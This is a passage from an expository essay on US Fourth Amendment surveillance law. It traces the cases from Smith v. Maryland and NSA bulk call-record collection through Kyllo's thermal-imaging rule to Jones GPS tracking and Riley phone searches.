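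Smith's lawyers argued that telephone companies usually kept no record of local calls like his. Blackmun answered that they were free to keep one, and he did not want constitutional protection to depend on a private company's billing practices. Smith also conceded that he would have no claim if a human operator had connected his calls. Blackmun saw no reason to treat an automatic switch differently.

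Justice Potter Stewart, who had written *Katz* and joined the majority in *Miller*, dissented in *Smith*. He pointed out that a telephone company also carries the conversation over its own equipment and may record it, yet *Katz* protects the conversation. Giving information to the company therefore cannot be enough to end protection. Blackmun replied that a pen register picks up no words and does not even reveal whether anyone answered. His reply concerns how little the police learned, and they can learn far more from a long list of numbers than from a short one. Stewart wrote that such a list could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called his dissent ahead of its time (EFF 2014).

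Marshall dissented mainly because callers had no real choice. The defendants in the informer cases had some say over whom they confided in, but a caller had to give the number to the telephone company or do without a telephone, which for many people was already a personal or professional necessity. Marshall thought it "idle" to speak of assuming a risk that people have no realistic way to avoid. He also argued that privacy is not all or nothing, so someone who tells a company a fact for a limited business purpose need not expect the company to release it for other purposes.

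Marshall also thought that if privacy protection depended on the risks people assumed, the government could set its own limits. If officials announced that they would read a random sample of first-class mail, anyone who then mailed a letter would have assumed the risk of its being read. Blackmun conceded in a footnote that judges would need a different inquiry if, for example, the government announced on television that it would enter homes without warrants. Marshall replied that the majority had not explained why pen registers were different. He would have asked what risks people should have to accept in a free society, and he would have required a warrant, partly to protect journalists' sources and members of unpopular political groups.

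The law professor Orin Kerr has defended the rule on other grounds. Without a telephone, Smith would have had to go to McDonough's house to threaten her, and anyone could have watched him go. Kerr argues that protecting the numbers Smith dialed would have given him a secrecy that earlier criminals lacked. This is a better argument than Blackmun's, but it supports watching a suspect, not collecting the call records of people whom nobody suspects.

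### What Congress and the states restored

Congress responded to *Miller* in under three years and to *Smith* after seven. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires federal agencies to give a bank's customer notice and a chance to object in court before they obtain his records. It does not bind state or local police. It also exempts grand jury subpoenas from the notice rule, so Miller would still have received no warning, though prosecutors must now present subpoenaed bank records to the grand jury. A customer can sue over a violation but cannot use the Act to keep the records out of his trial.

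The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 required police to get a court order for a pen register, but the order is much easier to get than a warrant. A government lawyer certifies that the numbers are likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, and the judge must then approve the request without weighing the evidence behind it. The law also doesn't bar courts from using evidence obtained in violation of it. By contrast, Title III, the 1968 wiretap law, requires probable cause and keeps illegally intercepted calls out of court.

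The highest courts of New Jersey (*State v. Hunt*, 1982), Colorado (*People v. Sporleder*, 1983) and Washington (*State v. Gunwall*, 1986) rejected *Smith* under their own constitutions and protected records of the numbers people call. Brennan had noted in *Miller* that state judges were increasingly relying on state constitutions to give broader protection. But state constitutions do not limit federal agents, and the federal government went on to make the largest use of *Smith*.

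### The whole country's calls

Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 of the act, as later amended, let the FBI obtain secret orders for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The orders came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created by Congress in 1978, which usually hears only the government's side in closed hearings. Starting in May 2006, the court ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American eavesdropping agency, daily records of all their customers' calls.

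In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described how the NSA used these records. They included the two numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what was said. Analysts began with a number that they had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group, and looked up every number in contact with it. They could then look up those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had been in touch with forty others, the three steps would take in up to about 65,000 numbers.

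Government lawyers defended the program by citing *Smith*. They argued that collecting the information was not a search because callers had given all of it to their telephone companies. This follows from Blackmun's reasoning about risk, even though the police in *Smith* used the pen register on only one suspect, in 1976, for a few days at most.

### Seven years without a challenger

The telephone companies could have contested the orders, but according to the Second Circuit they had little reason to, since the law shielded them from liability for complying. The law also forbade them to disclose the orders, so their customers were not told about them, just as Miller's banks had not told him about the subpoenas.

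People who only suspected they were under surveillance could not get their challenges heard. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, lawyers and human rights, labor and media organizations challenged a different program, under which the government intercepts the communications of foreigners abroad. They sued the day the law authorizing it passed in 2008, because they regularly spoke with people the government was likely to target. On February 26, 2013, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing, meaning they had no injury concrete enough to sue over.

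Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the challengers were guessing. They did not know whether the government would target their contacts, use this law to do so, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in the interception, or pick up the challengers' own conversations. They also could not rely on the money they had spent to avoid surveillance, because they had spent it out of their own fear. They argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito disagreed, and added that even if this were true, it would not be a reason to hear their case. To meet this standard, a challenger needed proof that normally only the government had.

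Proof of the telephone program became public on June 5, 2013, when the *Guardian* published a secret order directed to a Verizon company. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked the order. Larry Klayman, a lawyer, sued the day after publication, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within a week.

In *Klayman v. Obama*, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Klayman on December 16, 2013, finding that the program "almost certainly does violate a reasonable expectation of privacy", as EFF reported. He ordered the NSA to stop collecting the plaintiffs' records and destroy those it held, but suspended the order while the government appealed, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later noted. Eleven days after Leon's ruling, Judge William Pauley in New York held that *Smith* settled the question and dismissed the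 ACLU's case. The two trial judges had interpreted *Smith* in opposite ways, and neither ruling bound any other court.

On May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit reversed Judge Pauley's ruling. The ACLU had standing because the government's own order showed that it was collecting the group's records. The judges ruled on the statute alone and left open the Fourth Amendment question, which they thought difficult. They rejected the government's argument that every call record was relevant because its search method needed all of them, since the same theory would let it collect everyone's medical records and e-mail data. They declined to stop the program at once because section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was debating a replacement.

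The Second Circuit suggested that the surveillance court, which had repeatedly approved the program since 2006, had reached a different answer partly because it had heard only one side. Judge Robert Sack, concurring, recalled the 1971 fight over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The trial judge had seemed to favor the government until the *New York Times*'s lawyers, in a closed hearing, pressed a government witness to name the harm that publication would do. This is only one example, but it illustrates how a judge who hears only one side may miss the weak point in an argument.

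Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015 to end bulk collection of telephone records. According to the ACLU, the surveillance court then let the NSA restart the program for a 180-day transition. Meanwhile, an appeals court threw out Leon's order because the plaintiffs used a different Verizon company from the one in the leaked document and had not proved that the NSA held their records. Leon issued a new order in November for a customer of the right company, and the appeals court suspended it within days. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that under *Smith* the program was not a search. The program ended on November 28, 2015, and no appeals court had decided whether it was constitutional.

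### Moalin's phone

One criminal case continued after the program ended. In February 2013 a jury convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver, and three other Somali immigrants of sending $10,900 to the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The main evidence was a wiretap of Moalin's phone. Four months later, officials defending the NSA program told Congress that a tip from it had led the FBI to reopen an investigation of him. The defendants, who had not known that the NSA had his call records, asked for a new trial.

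In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave the fullest account of why *Smith* fits such a program badly. For years, the NSA had collected data that identified individual phones and could place a caller within about a square kilometer. It had also collected everyone else's records along with Moalin's. The government called this irrelevant because a person cannot assert other people's rights, and the surveillance court had reasoned that grouping together many people who have no Fourth Amendment interest does not create one.

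The Ninth Circuit answered that other people's records make each person's own more revealing. Suppose a woman calls her sister at two in the morning, they talk for an hour, and the sister immediately calls the woman's husband. The woman's record shows the late call, but the call to her husband appears in her sister's record. This is a strong reply because it explains how collecting more people's records changes what the government learns about one person, which the Supreme Court did not need to consider in *Miller* or *Smith*.

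Even so, the judges held only that the program had violated the surveillance statute. They said it may also have violated the Fourth Amendment but did not decide that question, and they upheld the convictions. They had read the classified file, which the defense lawyers could not see, and concluded that the phone records had not tainted the wiretap evidence. They wrote that if officials had given Congress a different impression, the file did not support it.

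The judges did hold that prosecutors must tell a defendant when they intend to use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance of him. In its 2013 *Amnesty* decision, the Supreme Court had said that its ruling did not put the 2008 law beyond judicial review, and the law itself required such notice. But the Ninth Circuit recounted that later in 2013 it emerged that the government had been using evidence from surveillance under that law in criminal cases without notifying the defendants.

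*Miller* still stands. In 2018 the justices refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records, which they distinguished from the "limited types of personal information" in bank records. Wostbrock, in *Miller in a Cashless Society*, argues that this description depends on an outdated picture of financial technology and how people use it. Agents learned from a few microfilmed checks that Miller had bought sheet metal, but a year of card payments can show where a person eats, travels and sees a doctor.

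## Heat scans of a home: Kyllo (2001)

In *Kyllo*, federal agents collected information themselves by measuring the heat coming off a man's house, whereas in *Miller* and *Smith* the government got its information from companies.

William Elliott, an agent of the federal Bureau of Land Management, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home, one unit of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers typically use high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. Elliott subpoenaed Kyllo's utility records and concluded that his electricity use was abnormally high. Then, at 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, he and Sergeant Daniel Haas of the Oregon National Guard scanned the building from a parked car with a thermal imager, a camera that shows differences in heat as shades of gray. The roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of his home and much warmer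 than his neighbors' homes.

A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, the bills and informants' tips, and agents found more than 100 plants. Kyllo pleaded guilty on condition that he could still challenge the search on appeal, and received a 63-month sentence.

### Nine years to a ruling

Infrared imaging appeared in federal cases well before *Kyllo*, and a 1992 Justice Department opinion cited one from 1978. Drug agents began pointing imagers at suspected indoor growers in the late 1980s. In *United States v. Penny-Feeney* (1991), which followed an April 1990 raid, a federal district judge in Hawaii compared the heat leaving a house to garbage, which the Supreme Court had let police search without a warrant.

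Appeals courts mostly agreed. In *United States of America v. Jerry Ford* (1994), Florida agents had scanned a mobile home, and the Eleventh Circuit held that Ford could expect no privacy in the heat he vented from it. The Fifth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits also sided with the police in 1994 and 1995. A Tenth Circuit panel ruled in 1995 that a thermal scan was a search, but the full court vacated that opinion and decided the case on other grounds. But the highest courts of Washington and Montana ruled against thermal scans under their state constitutions.

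On Kyllo's first appeal, in 1994, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for a hearing on whether the imager could detect sexual activity in a bedroom or only hot spots on a wall. Kyllo's expert played a tape in which an imager of the same model detected a person waving inside a car with closed, tinted windows. A government witness who had worked for the manufacturer conceded that an imager could show people embracing if the window was open and it was dark. The trial judge still found that the device had recorded only heat escaping from the house.

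In the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Danny Lee Kyllo* (1998), two of the three judges held that the scan was a search. Judge Robert Merhige, visiting from Virginia, wrote that an officer who knew the layout of a home could tell when the people inside were using the shower or the oven. In July 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew his opinion, having drawn Judge Melvin Brunetti to replace him on the panel. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Danny Lee Kyllo* (1999) then held, again by two to one, that the scan was not a search. Judge Michael Hawkins, who had dissented the first time, wrote that the imager "intruded into nothing" and refused to judge it by what better models might someday do. Judge John Noonan, now dissenting, answered that people throw garbage away on purpose but do not think about the heat that leaves their houses. Hawkins and Noonan had both kept their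 original positions, so the result changed because Brunetti replaced Merhige.

By then every federal appeals court that had settled the question had sided with the police. The Supreme Court usually waits for appeals courts to disagree, but it took the case without such a split and ruled five to four for Kyllo on June 11, 2001. The act-to-ruling delay was nearly nine and a half years, about three times as long as in *Katz*, *Miller* or *Smith*. The courts spent much of that time establishing what the device could do and deciding the same appeal twice. The use-to-ruling delay for scans of homes was at least eleven years.

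### Scalia's rule

In the Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for an unusual majority that included David Souter, Clarence Thomas, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer. He acknowledged the common criticism that the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test is circular, since people's expectations depend partly on what courts allow. But he thought judges did not need to guess whether an expectation of privacy inside the home was reasonable, because the common law had long protected it. He warned that if the Court gave up that minimum of privacy, the police could use better equipment to erode people's privacy.

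Under Justice Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could not otherwise have learned without physically intruding, "at least where" the technology is "not in general public use". He wrote that the rule would preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

The government argued that the imager had picked up only heat on the outside of the house. Scalia replied that the FBI's recorder in *Katz* had picked up only the sound that reached the outside of the telephone booth. If the government's argument were right, police could also aim a powerful microphone or a satellite at a house without a warrant.

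The government also argued that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that in a home "all details are intimate details". The Court had already held that officers conducted a search when they learned only that a can of ether was in a house, and when they read a serial number on a turntable. Scalia added that even a crude imager might reveal when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly bath, while an advanced one might show only that somebody had left a closet light on. An officer could not know beforehand what a scan would reveal, so under the government's approach he could not know whether he needed a warrant. The justices reasoned in much the same way in *Chatrie* in 2026.

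Scalia conceded that a viewer of the thermal-imaging tape might well think Kyllo had lost no significant privacy. But he wrote that the Court's rule had to take account of more advanced systems already in use or in development. In a footnote he listed projects on a Justice Department program's website, including a "Radar Flashlight" for detecting people through interior walls.

The justices sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the tips and the bills were enough for a warrant without the scan, so the ruling did not by itself free Kyllo.

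### Stevens's dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy, distinguished "through-the-wall" surveillance from "off-the-wall" observation. He argued that heat, like the smell of cooking, enters the public domain when it leaves a building. A passerby might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. In his view, the agents had measured something exposed to the public, and the conclusion they drew from it was not a search.

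Scalia had the stronger argument. Stevens accepted that the case would be different for an imager that showed activity inside the house, but that imager would also only measure heat that had reached the outside. His distinction therefore depended on how much detail the police got, and Scalia had said no officer could apply that line in advance. Stevens's snow example doesn't help him, because nobody standing outside could have compared the heat of Kyllo's rooms by eye that night.

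Stevens was more persuasive about the scope of the rule. He argued that it was too narrow because it covered only homes, although Katz had been in a telephone booth and an office can be as private as a home. He also argued that it was too broad. The Court had held in 1983 that a drug dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, because it reveals only whether drugs are present, but under Scalia's rule police would need a warrant to use a machine that did the same thing from outside a house. They would also need one for a sensor that detected only deadly bacteria or explosives.

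Stevens's last objection was that the Court had ruled on equipment that was not before it. He thought legislators should deal with these questions first, and that the Court should not "shackle them with prematurely devised constitutional constraints". The history of wiretaps and bank records only partly supports him. Congress did act after *Olmstead*, *Miller* and *Smith*, but police went on tapping telephones under the 1934 law, and the later statutes gave customers much less than a warrant requirement. Legislatures can, however, set rules that a court deciding one case cannot. *Ohio Law Sets New Rules for Police Drone Searches, Surveillance* (2026), on the police news site Officer.com, reports that Ohio now requires a warrant before police use drones to observe the interior of homes and businesses, except in emergencies. The law covers offices, which Stevens thought the Court's rule left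 unprotected, but it came 25 years after *Kyllo* and binds police in only one state.

### "Not in general public use"

The majority did not say how many people must use a device before it is in general public use. Stevens doubted the majority's assumption that the imager was not in general public use in 2001. According to the record, the manufacturer had made close to a thousand units of this model and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. Scalia replied only that the Court could "quite confidently" say thermal imaging was not routine.

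Stevens called the general-public-use condition "somewhat perverse", because a device threatens privacy more as more people own it. Suppose an imager costs $20,000 and only a few laboratories have one. Neighbors are unlikely to scan a house, and the police need a warrant to do it. Ten years later, hardware stores sell the imager for $100. Anyone on the street can now scan the house, so the police may scan it without a warrant. The homeowner loses the protection without having done anything, and without a legislature or court deciding that it should end.

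The general-use condition also conflicts with both of Scalia's reasons for the rule. He wanted a clear line that officers could apply in advance, but an officer cannot look up when a device came into general use. He also wanted to preserve the privacy of 1791, when nobody could read a letter from across the street with binoculars. The number of people who own such binoculars now does not change how much privacy people had then. The law professor Christopher Slobogin warned in *Peeping Techno-Toms and the Fourth Amendment* (2002) that, because of this exception, the ruling might protect the home less than it first appeared to. In *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011), he added that the founding generation heated with fires, whose smoke anyone could see from the road, so a judge who faithfully copied colonial conditions might have allowed the scan. This second point is weaker, because chimney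 smoke reveals much less than an image of which walls are warm.

To justify the condition, Scalia cited a 1986 ruling that a man could not expect privacy for marijuana plants in his fenced yard when aircraft routinely flew overhead. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can the Police Now Use Thermal Imaging Devices Without a Warrant?* (2010), Orin Kerr suggested that the Court may also have included it because courts had allowed police to use flashlights since the 1920s, and a flashlight also lets an officer see what he otherwise could not.

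Kerr was asking whether thermal devices had already come into general public use, which would undo Kyllo's warrant requirement. By 2010 shops were selling infrared thermometers for $50 to $150, mostly for finding drafts and overheating engines, and full thermal cameras for about $2,000. One winter he pointed his own $120 thermometer at his house and could work out roughly where the radiators were. He was unsure how a court would rule, partly because a judge could treat the thermometer and the camera as either one kind of device or two. Since then thermal cameras have become available as phone attachments and drone sensors, and prices have kept falling gradually, according to TS2's *Thermal Vision Tech Showdown 2025* (2025), a vendor's market guide. A court that applied the condition literally would now find it hard to explain why police need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home.

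Judges have applied Kyllo's "general public use" condition to other devices. In 2010 a California appeals court held that police use of night-vision goggles was not a search, because the public could buy the goggles online and in sporting goods stores. *Use of Night-Vision Goggles Not A Fourth Amendment Search*, a blog post by Dissent (2010), quotes the passage. If being on sale is enough, thermal cameras are in general public use too.

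In Waterbury, Connecticut, in May 2022, officers held iPhones up to the tinted windows of Christopher Poller's parked car and saw two guns and what looked like drugs on the screen. The trial judge held that this was not a search, because an iPhone camera is in general public use. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Poller* (2025), mainly because people could see through the tint in other ways, for instance by leaning close to the window and cupping their hands around their eyes. It also stressed that Scalia's opinion in *Kyllo* was about homes. So *Kyllo* may not protect a defendant outside his home, even though prosecutors can still use its exception for technology in general public use against him.

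The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this reasoning under the state constitution in *State of Alaska v. John William McKelvey III* (2024). Police had photographed a man's property from the air with a zoom lens, and the state pointed out that such lenses are common. The court replied that if police could freely use whatever is commercially available, constitutional protection would shrink as technology advanced (quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom lens aerial photos of residents lawns*).

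### A rule written ahead of the technology

*Kyllo*'s protection of the home has held up well. In 2013 five justices, with Scalia again writing, held that police conduct a search when they bring a drug-sniffing dog onto a front porch. They relied on the physical intrusion, but three of them added that *Kyllo* would have led to the same result. Prosecutors in California still treat *Kyllo* as good law on heat scans. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 38*, part of a legal manual, lists thermal imagers, unlike binoculars, among the devices for which courts are more likely to require a warrant.

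Kerr reads *Kyllo* as an attempt to restore a balance of power that the thermal imager had upset, but he thinks the Court should generally avoid ruling early on new technologies. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), he argued that judges cannot know how to restore the old balance until a technology and its uses have settled down, and that early rulings carry a high risk of error. He considered temporary rules but thought them generally inferior to waiting.

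*Kyllo* shows the harm that waiting can do. While the case was pending, police in Texas, Illinois and Florida could scan homes without a warrant because their appeals courts had allowed it. If the justices had then approved the crude imager on its own facts, as Stevens wanted, lower courts would have started from that approval when judging better imagers, and a challenge to one of those might have taken another nine years. The same thing happened with *Smith*, a ruling about one man's call records that government lawyers later used to defend collecting the whole country's.

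Scalia avoided that by basing the main part of his rule on what the police learn and where they learn it from. Neither depends on the design of the device, so he had to predict very little about technology, and the rule can cover a radar flashlight as easily as a heat camera. But the public-use condition depends on sales figures, which he could not predict and which change the law without anyone bringing a case. This condition is also the part of the rule that lets the outcome change over time, and it does so in the wrong direction, because the rule becomes looser as the equipment spreads.

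The Court could drop the "general public use" condition without overruling *Kyllo*. Scalia wrote that the rule applied "at least" where a device was not in general public use, which leaves open whether it also covers common devices. He added in a footnote that the Court declined "in this case" to reexamine the condition. Until the justices hear a case about a common device aimed at a home, lower courts have to decide for themselves how common a device must be to count as in general public use.

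## Car trackers and phones seized at arrest: Jones (2012) and Riley (2014)

Danny Kyllo won because agents learned something about the inside of his home. Police who track a car mostly learn where it goes on public roads, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that they didn't need a warrant for this.

### Beepers

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Minnesota narcotics officers suspected a former 3M employee of buying chemicals to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper (a battery-powered radio transmitter) in a five-gallon drum of chloroform and followed the car carrying it. After the men moved the drum to a second car, its driver began evasive maneuvers, and the officers lost sight of him and then lost the signal. About an hour later, a helicopter crew picked it up again at Knotts's cabin in Wisconsin. Officers watched the cabin for three days,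 got a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

All nine justices agreed that monitoring the beeper was not a search. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five of them, reasoned that the driver had "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" where he was going. He quoted *Smith*, the 1979 ruling on dialed numbers, for the same idea. He wrote that a police car following at a distance could have seen everything the beeper revealed, although the officers who tried to follow had lost the car.

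Knotts's lawyers warned that the government would be able to watch any citizen around the clock without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist answered that if such "dragnet-type" practices ever occurred, "there will be time enough then" to decide whether different principles applied. Justice William Brennan, concurring, wrote that the case would have been much harder if Knotts had challenged the planting of the beeper, because *Katz* had not removed the older protection against physical intrusion. Judges and justices returned to both points in *Jones*.

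In *United States v. Karo* (1984), drug agents put a beeper in a can of ether and monitored it as the suspects moved it between houses and storage lockers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that monitoring a beeper inside a private home without a warrant is a search, because an agent would have needed a warrant to go in and check for the can. The defendants still lost, since the agents had enough untainted information to support their search warrant. According to a Justice Department filing, agents tracked the ether in August and September 1980, so the ruling came less than four years later. Federal appeals courts had been ruling on beepers since at least 1976, so police had been using them for at least seven years when the Court decided *Knotts*.

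### Twenty-eight days of driving

Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and investigators suspected him of running a cocaine ring. In 2005 they got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep, which he drove. The warrant required them to install it within ten days and inside the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so the courts treated the tracking as warrantless. If the investigators had followed the warrant's terms, the government might never have had to defend tracking a car without one.

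While the Jeep was moving, the device reported its position every seven seconds, to within 50 to 100 feet. Over 28 days it produced more than 2,000 pages of data, which placed Jones at a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. The trial judge relied on *Knotts* and excluded only the readings from inside his garage. A jury convicted Jones, and he received a life sentence. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the conviction in 2010, and the Supreme Court affirmed on January 23, 2012, a little over six years after the tracking.

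All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search but disagreed about why, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* explains. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five, returned to the trespass test. He reasoned that a car is an "effect" and that the police had physically intruded on it to get information. In his view, *Katz* had added to the trespass test without replacing it.

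Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, called this reasoning "highly artificial". He would have held that short-term tracking on public streets is not a search but that longer tracking usually is, because people do not expect the police to record their every movement for a month. Before computers, such tracking was practical only for suspects of exceptional interest. He did not set an exact limit but said that four weeks was too long.

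Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave Scalia his fifth vote but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking. She went further than either by questioning whether people should lose all protection for information they give to companies. The privacy-law site TeachPrivacy notes that the justices drew on her opinion in later location cases, including *Chatrie*.

Scalia's approach resembles *Silverman* (1961), in which a spike in a shared wall let the justices rule against the police without reconsidering *Olmstead*. Attaching a small device to the Jeep did Jones no harm in itself. He lost a month of privacy in his movements, which the police could have taken without touching the car if the manufacturer had built in a tracker. Scalia wrote that *Katz* would govern tracking without physical contact, but he did not resolve those cases, which are more common. The Court also did not decide whether the police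 need a warrant for GPS tracking, because the government had not argued the point in the lower courts.

Prosecutors soon tested the gap by trying to convict Jones again using four months of cell-site location information, the phone company's records of which towers his phone had connected to (Kerr, 2012, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*). Investigators had obtained those records with court orders that required less than probable cause. The FBI was more cautious and turned off about 3,000 of its trackers after the ruling. One of its lawyers explained that the bureau had to anticipate where the concurring opinions might lead, even though they were not binding.

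### The mosaic theory

Alito and Sotomayor reasoned similarly to the appeals court. Judge Douglas Ginsburg had written that a stranger might see one of Jones's trips, but the chance that anyone would see a whole month of them was "essentially nil". He added that the whole month reveals more than the separate trips do. Daily visits to a liquor store, for example, reveal much more about a person than a single visit does.

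Kerr named this the mosaic theory, under which many acts that are not searches can together amount to one. The government had long used the same idea to argue that it must keep harmless-looking facts secret because an enemy could piece them together. Ginsburg relied on a 1989 ruling that let the FBI withhold people's criminal records, even though each conviction in them was already public.

Kerr thinks courts should reject the theory. Judges have traditionally asked whether each step of an investigation was a search. If they add the steps together, they have to decide how long is too long and which methods count. Suppose federal agents track a car for ten days, and a local force then follows it with street cameras for another ten. A judge would have to decide whether that is one search of twenty days or none at all. The officers would face the same question during the surveillance, and Scalia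 had insisted in *Kyllo* that police must be able to know in advance whether they need a warrant. Kerr expected the technology to be obsolete by the time courts answered these questions. He preferred the approach of *Katz*, in which the Court rules that a particular step is always a search.

One reply is that the line may be measurable. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a computer scientist's blog post, describes a study he wrote with the law professor Renée Hutchins and two others, which used machine learning to investigate whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and when a mosaic forms. But such a threshold depends on how much software can infer from a given amount of data, so it would shrink as software improved. A simpler reply is that judges often pick a number. In 1991 the Court said that someone arrested without a warrant should generally have a judge review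 the arrest within 48 hours, although the forty-ninth hour is not different in kind.

Kerr's worry about delay is harder to answer, because neither Alito nor Sotomayor said exactly how long tracking could last before it became a search. He also feared that mosaic rulings would discourage Congress from writing clearer rules. The history of wiretapping is evidence against this, since Congress passed Title III about six months after *Katz*. After *Jones*, with the question still open, Congress passed none of the pending bills that would have required a warrant for location data.

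### Fear of error in Quon

Two years before *Jones*, the justices had been reluctant to make rules for new technology. In *Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department had given its officers pagers and paid for a fixed number of characters a month. Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding his limit, and in 2002 the chief obtained transcripts of messages to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. They showed that in August Quon had sent or received 456 messages during working hours, at most 57 of them about work, and that some of the others were sexually explicit. Quon sued over the search of his messages.

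All the justices agreed that the audit was reasonable, because it had a legitimate purpose and covered only two months. They did not decide whether Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the messages. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that judges risk error by saying too much about a new technology "before its role in society has become clear", and cited *Olmstead* as an example of such an error.

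Scalia refused to join that part. He agreed that the Court did not need to decide the question in this case, but objected to the suggestion that judges should decide less when a case involves electronics. He wrote that when judges have to rule, changing times are "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

*Olmstead* is a poor example for Kennedy's point, because the telephone's role was already clear by 1928. The majority went wrong by insisting on a physical entry, and waiting would not have prevented that mistake. The ruling in *Quon* also left employees without an answer about their messages nearly eight years after the audit.

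### Riley's phone

In August 2009 police in San Diego stopped David Riley for driving with an expired registration. They found two loaded guns under the hood and arrested him. An officer took a smartphone from Riley's pocket, looked through it and saw signs of gang membership. Prosecutors charged him with a shooting from a few weeks earlier, partly because of what police found on the phone. The California courts allowed the evidence under *People v. Diaz* (2011), in which the state's highest court had let police search the phone of anyone they lawfully arrested, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

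The rule behind *Diaz* came from *United States v. Robinson* (1973). An officer arrested a man for driving with a revoked license, felt a crumpled cigarette packet in his coat and found heroin capsules inside. The Supreme Court held that after a lawful arrest police may search the person and what he is carrying, even if they have no reason to expect a weapon or evidence. It justified searches at arrest on the grounds that the person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence.

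In *Riley v. California* (2014), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to apply this rule to the data on a phone. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that neither justification fits, because data cannot hurt an officer and the owner cannot delete anything from a phone once police hold it. The government had argued that an accomplice might erase the data remotely. Roberts saw little evidence that this was common, and noted that officers can switch a phone off or put it in a foil bag that blocks radio signals. In an emergency, they can still search it without a warrant.

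He also thought that *Robinson* had assumed a small loss of privacy, because people can carry only so much in their pockets. The best-selling smartphone of the time came with 16 gigabytes of storage, enough for millions of pages of text, thousands of pictures or hundreds of videos. The government called a search of all this data "materially indistinguishable" from a search of a wallet, which Roberts compared to equating "a ride on horseback" with "a flight to the moon". More than 90% of American adults owned a cell phone, and in one poll nearly three-quarters of smartphone users said they were within five feet of their phones most of the time.

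Roberts also rejected the government's narrower proposals. One, based on *Smith*, would have let police look at call logs. In the companion case, *United States v. Wurie*, police had used the log on a drug suspect's phone to find his home. Roberts pointed out that the log contained more than numbers, since the owner had added the label "my house." Another proposal would have let police read any data on a phone that they could have read on paper. Roberts answered that someone might once have carried a bank statement in his pocket, but not every statement from the last five years. Police could still get those statements from the bank with a subpoena, because *Miller* remained good law.

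Alito agreed with the result but found it odd that officers without a warrant could still read a paper phone bill found in a suspect's pocket, but not the list of calls on his phone. He saw no workable alternative for the time being, and said he would reconsider if legislators drew reasonable distinctions.

### Why the justices agreed about phones

The Court decided *Riley* almost five years after the arrest and *Wurie* almost seven years after police searched the phone, so the cases were not much quicker than *Jones*. The Court could have taken up the question sooner, but in October 2010 it declined to review *Ohio v. Smith*, in which Ohio's highest court had forbidden such searches. The delay between the technology coming into use and the Court's ruling was shorter for phones than for trackers. Smartphones had been common for only a few years before *Riley*, whereas the Ninth Circuit had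 upheld electronic tracking of a vehicle in 1999, more than twelve years before *Jones*.

The same nine justices decided *Jones* and *Riley*, so changes on the Court cannot explain why they agreed on their reasons in *Riley* but not in *Jones*. The legal questions were different. In *Jones* the justices had to decide what counts as a search, and they had two competing tests. In *Riley* the United States and California both conceded that the police had searched the phones, so the only dispute was whether an exception to the warrant requirement applied. The justices could answer that with one rule for all phones, without deciding how many days of surveillance were too many. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the cases therefore did not raise the question of whether collecting large amounts of digital information is a search in other circumstances.

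Getting a warrant to search a seized phone was also a small burden on the police. They already had the phone, and Roberts noted that in one jurisdiction judges received requests on their iPads and returned signed warrants in under 15 minutes. By contrast, police often want to track a suspect because they do not yet have the probable cause a warrant requires.

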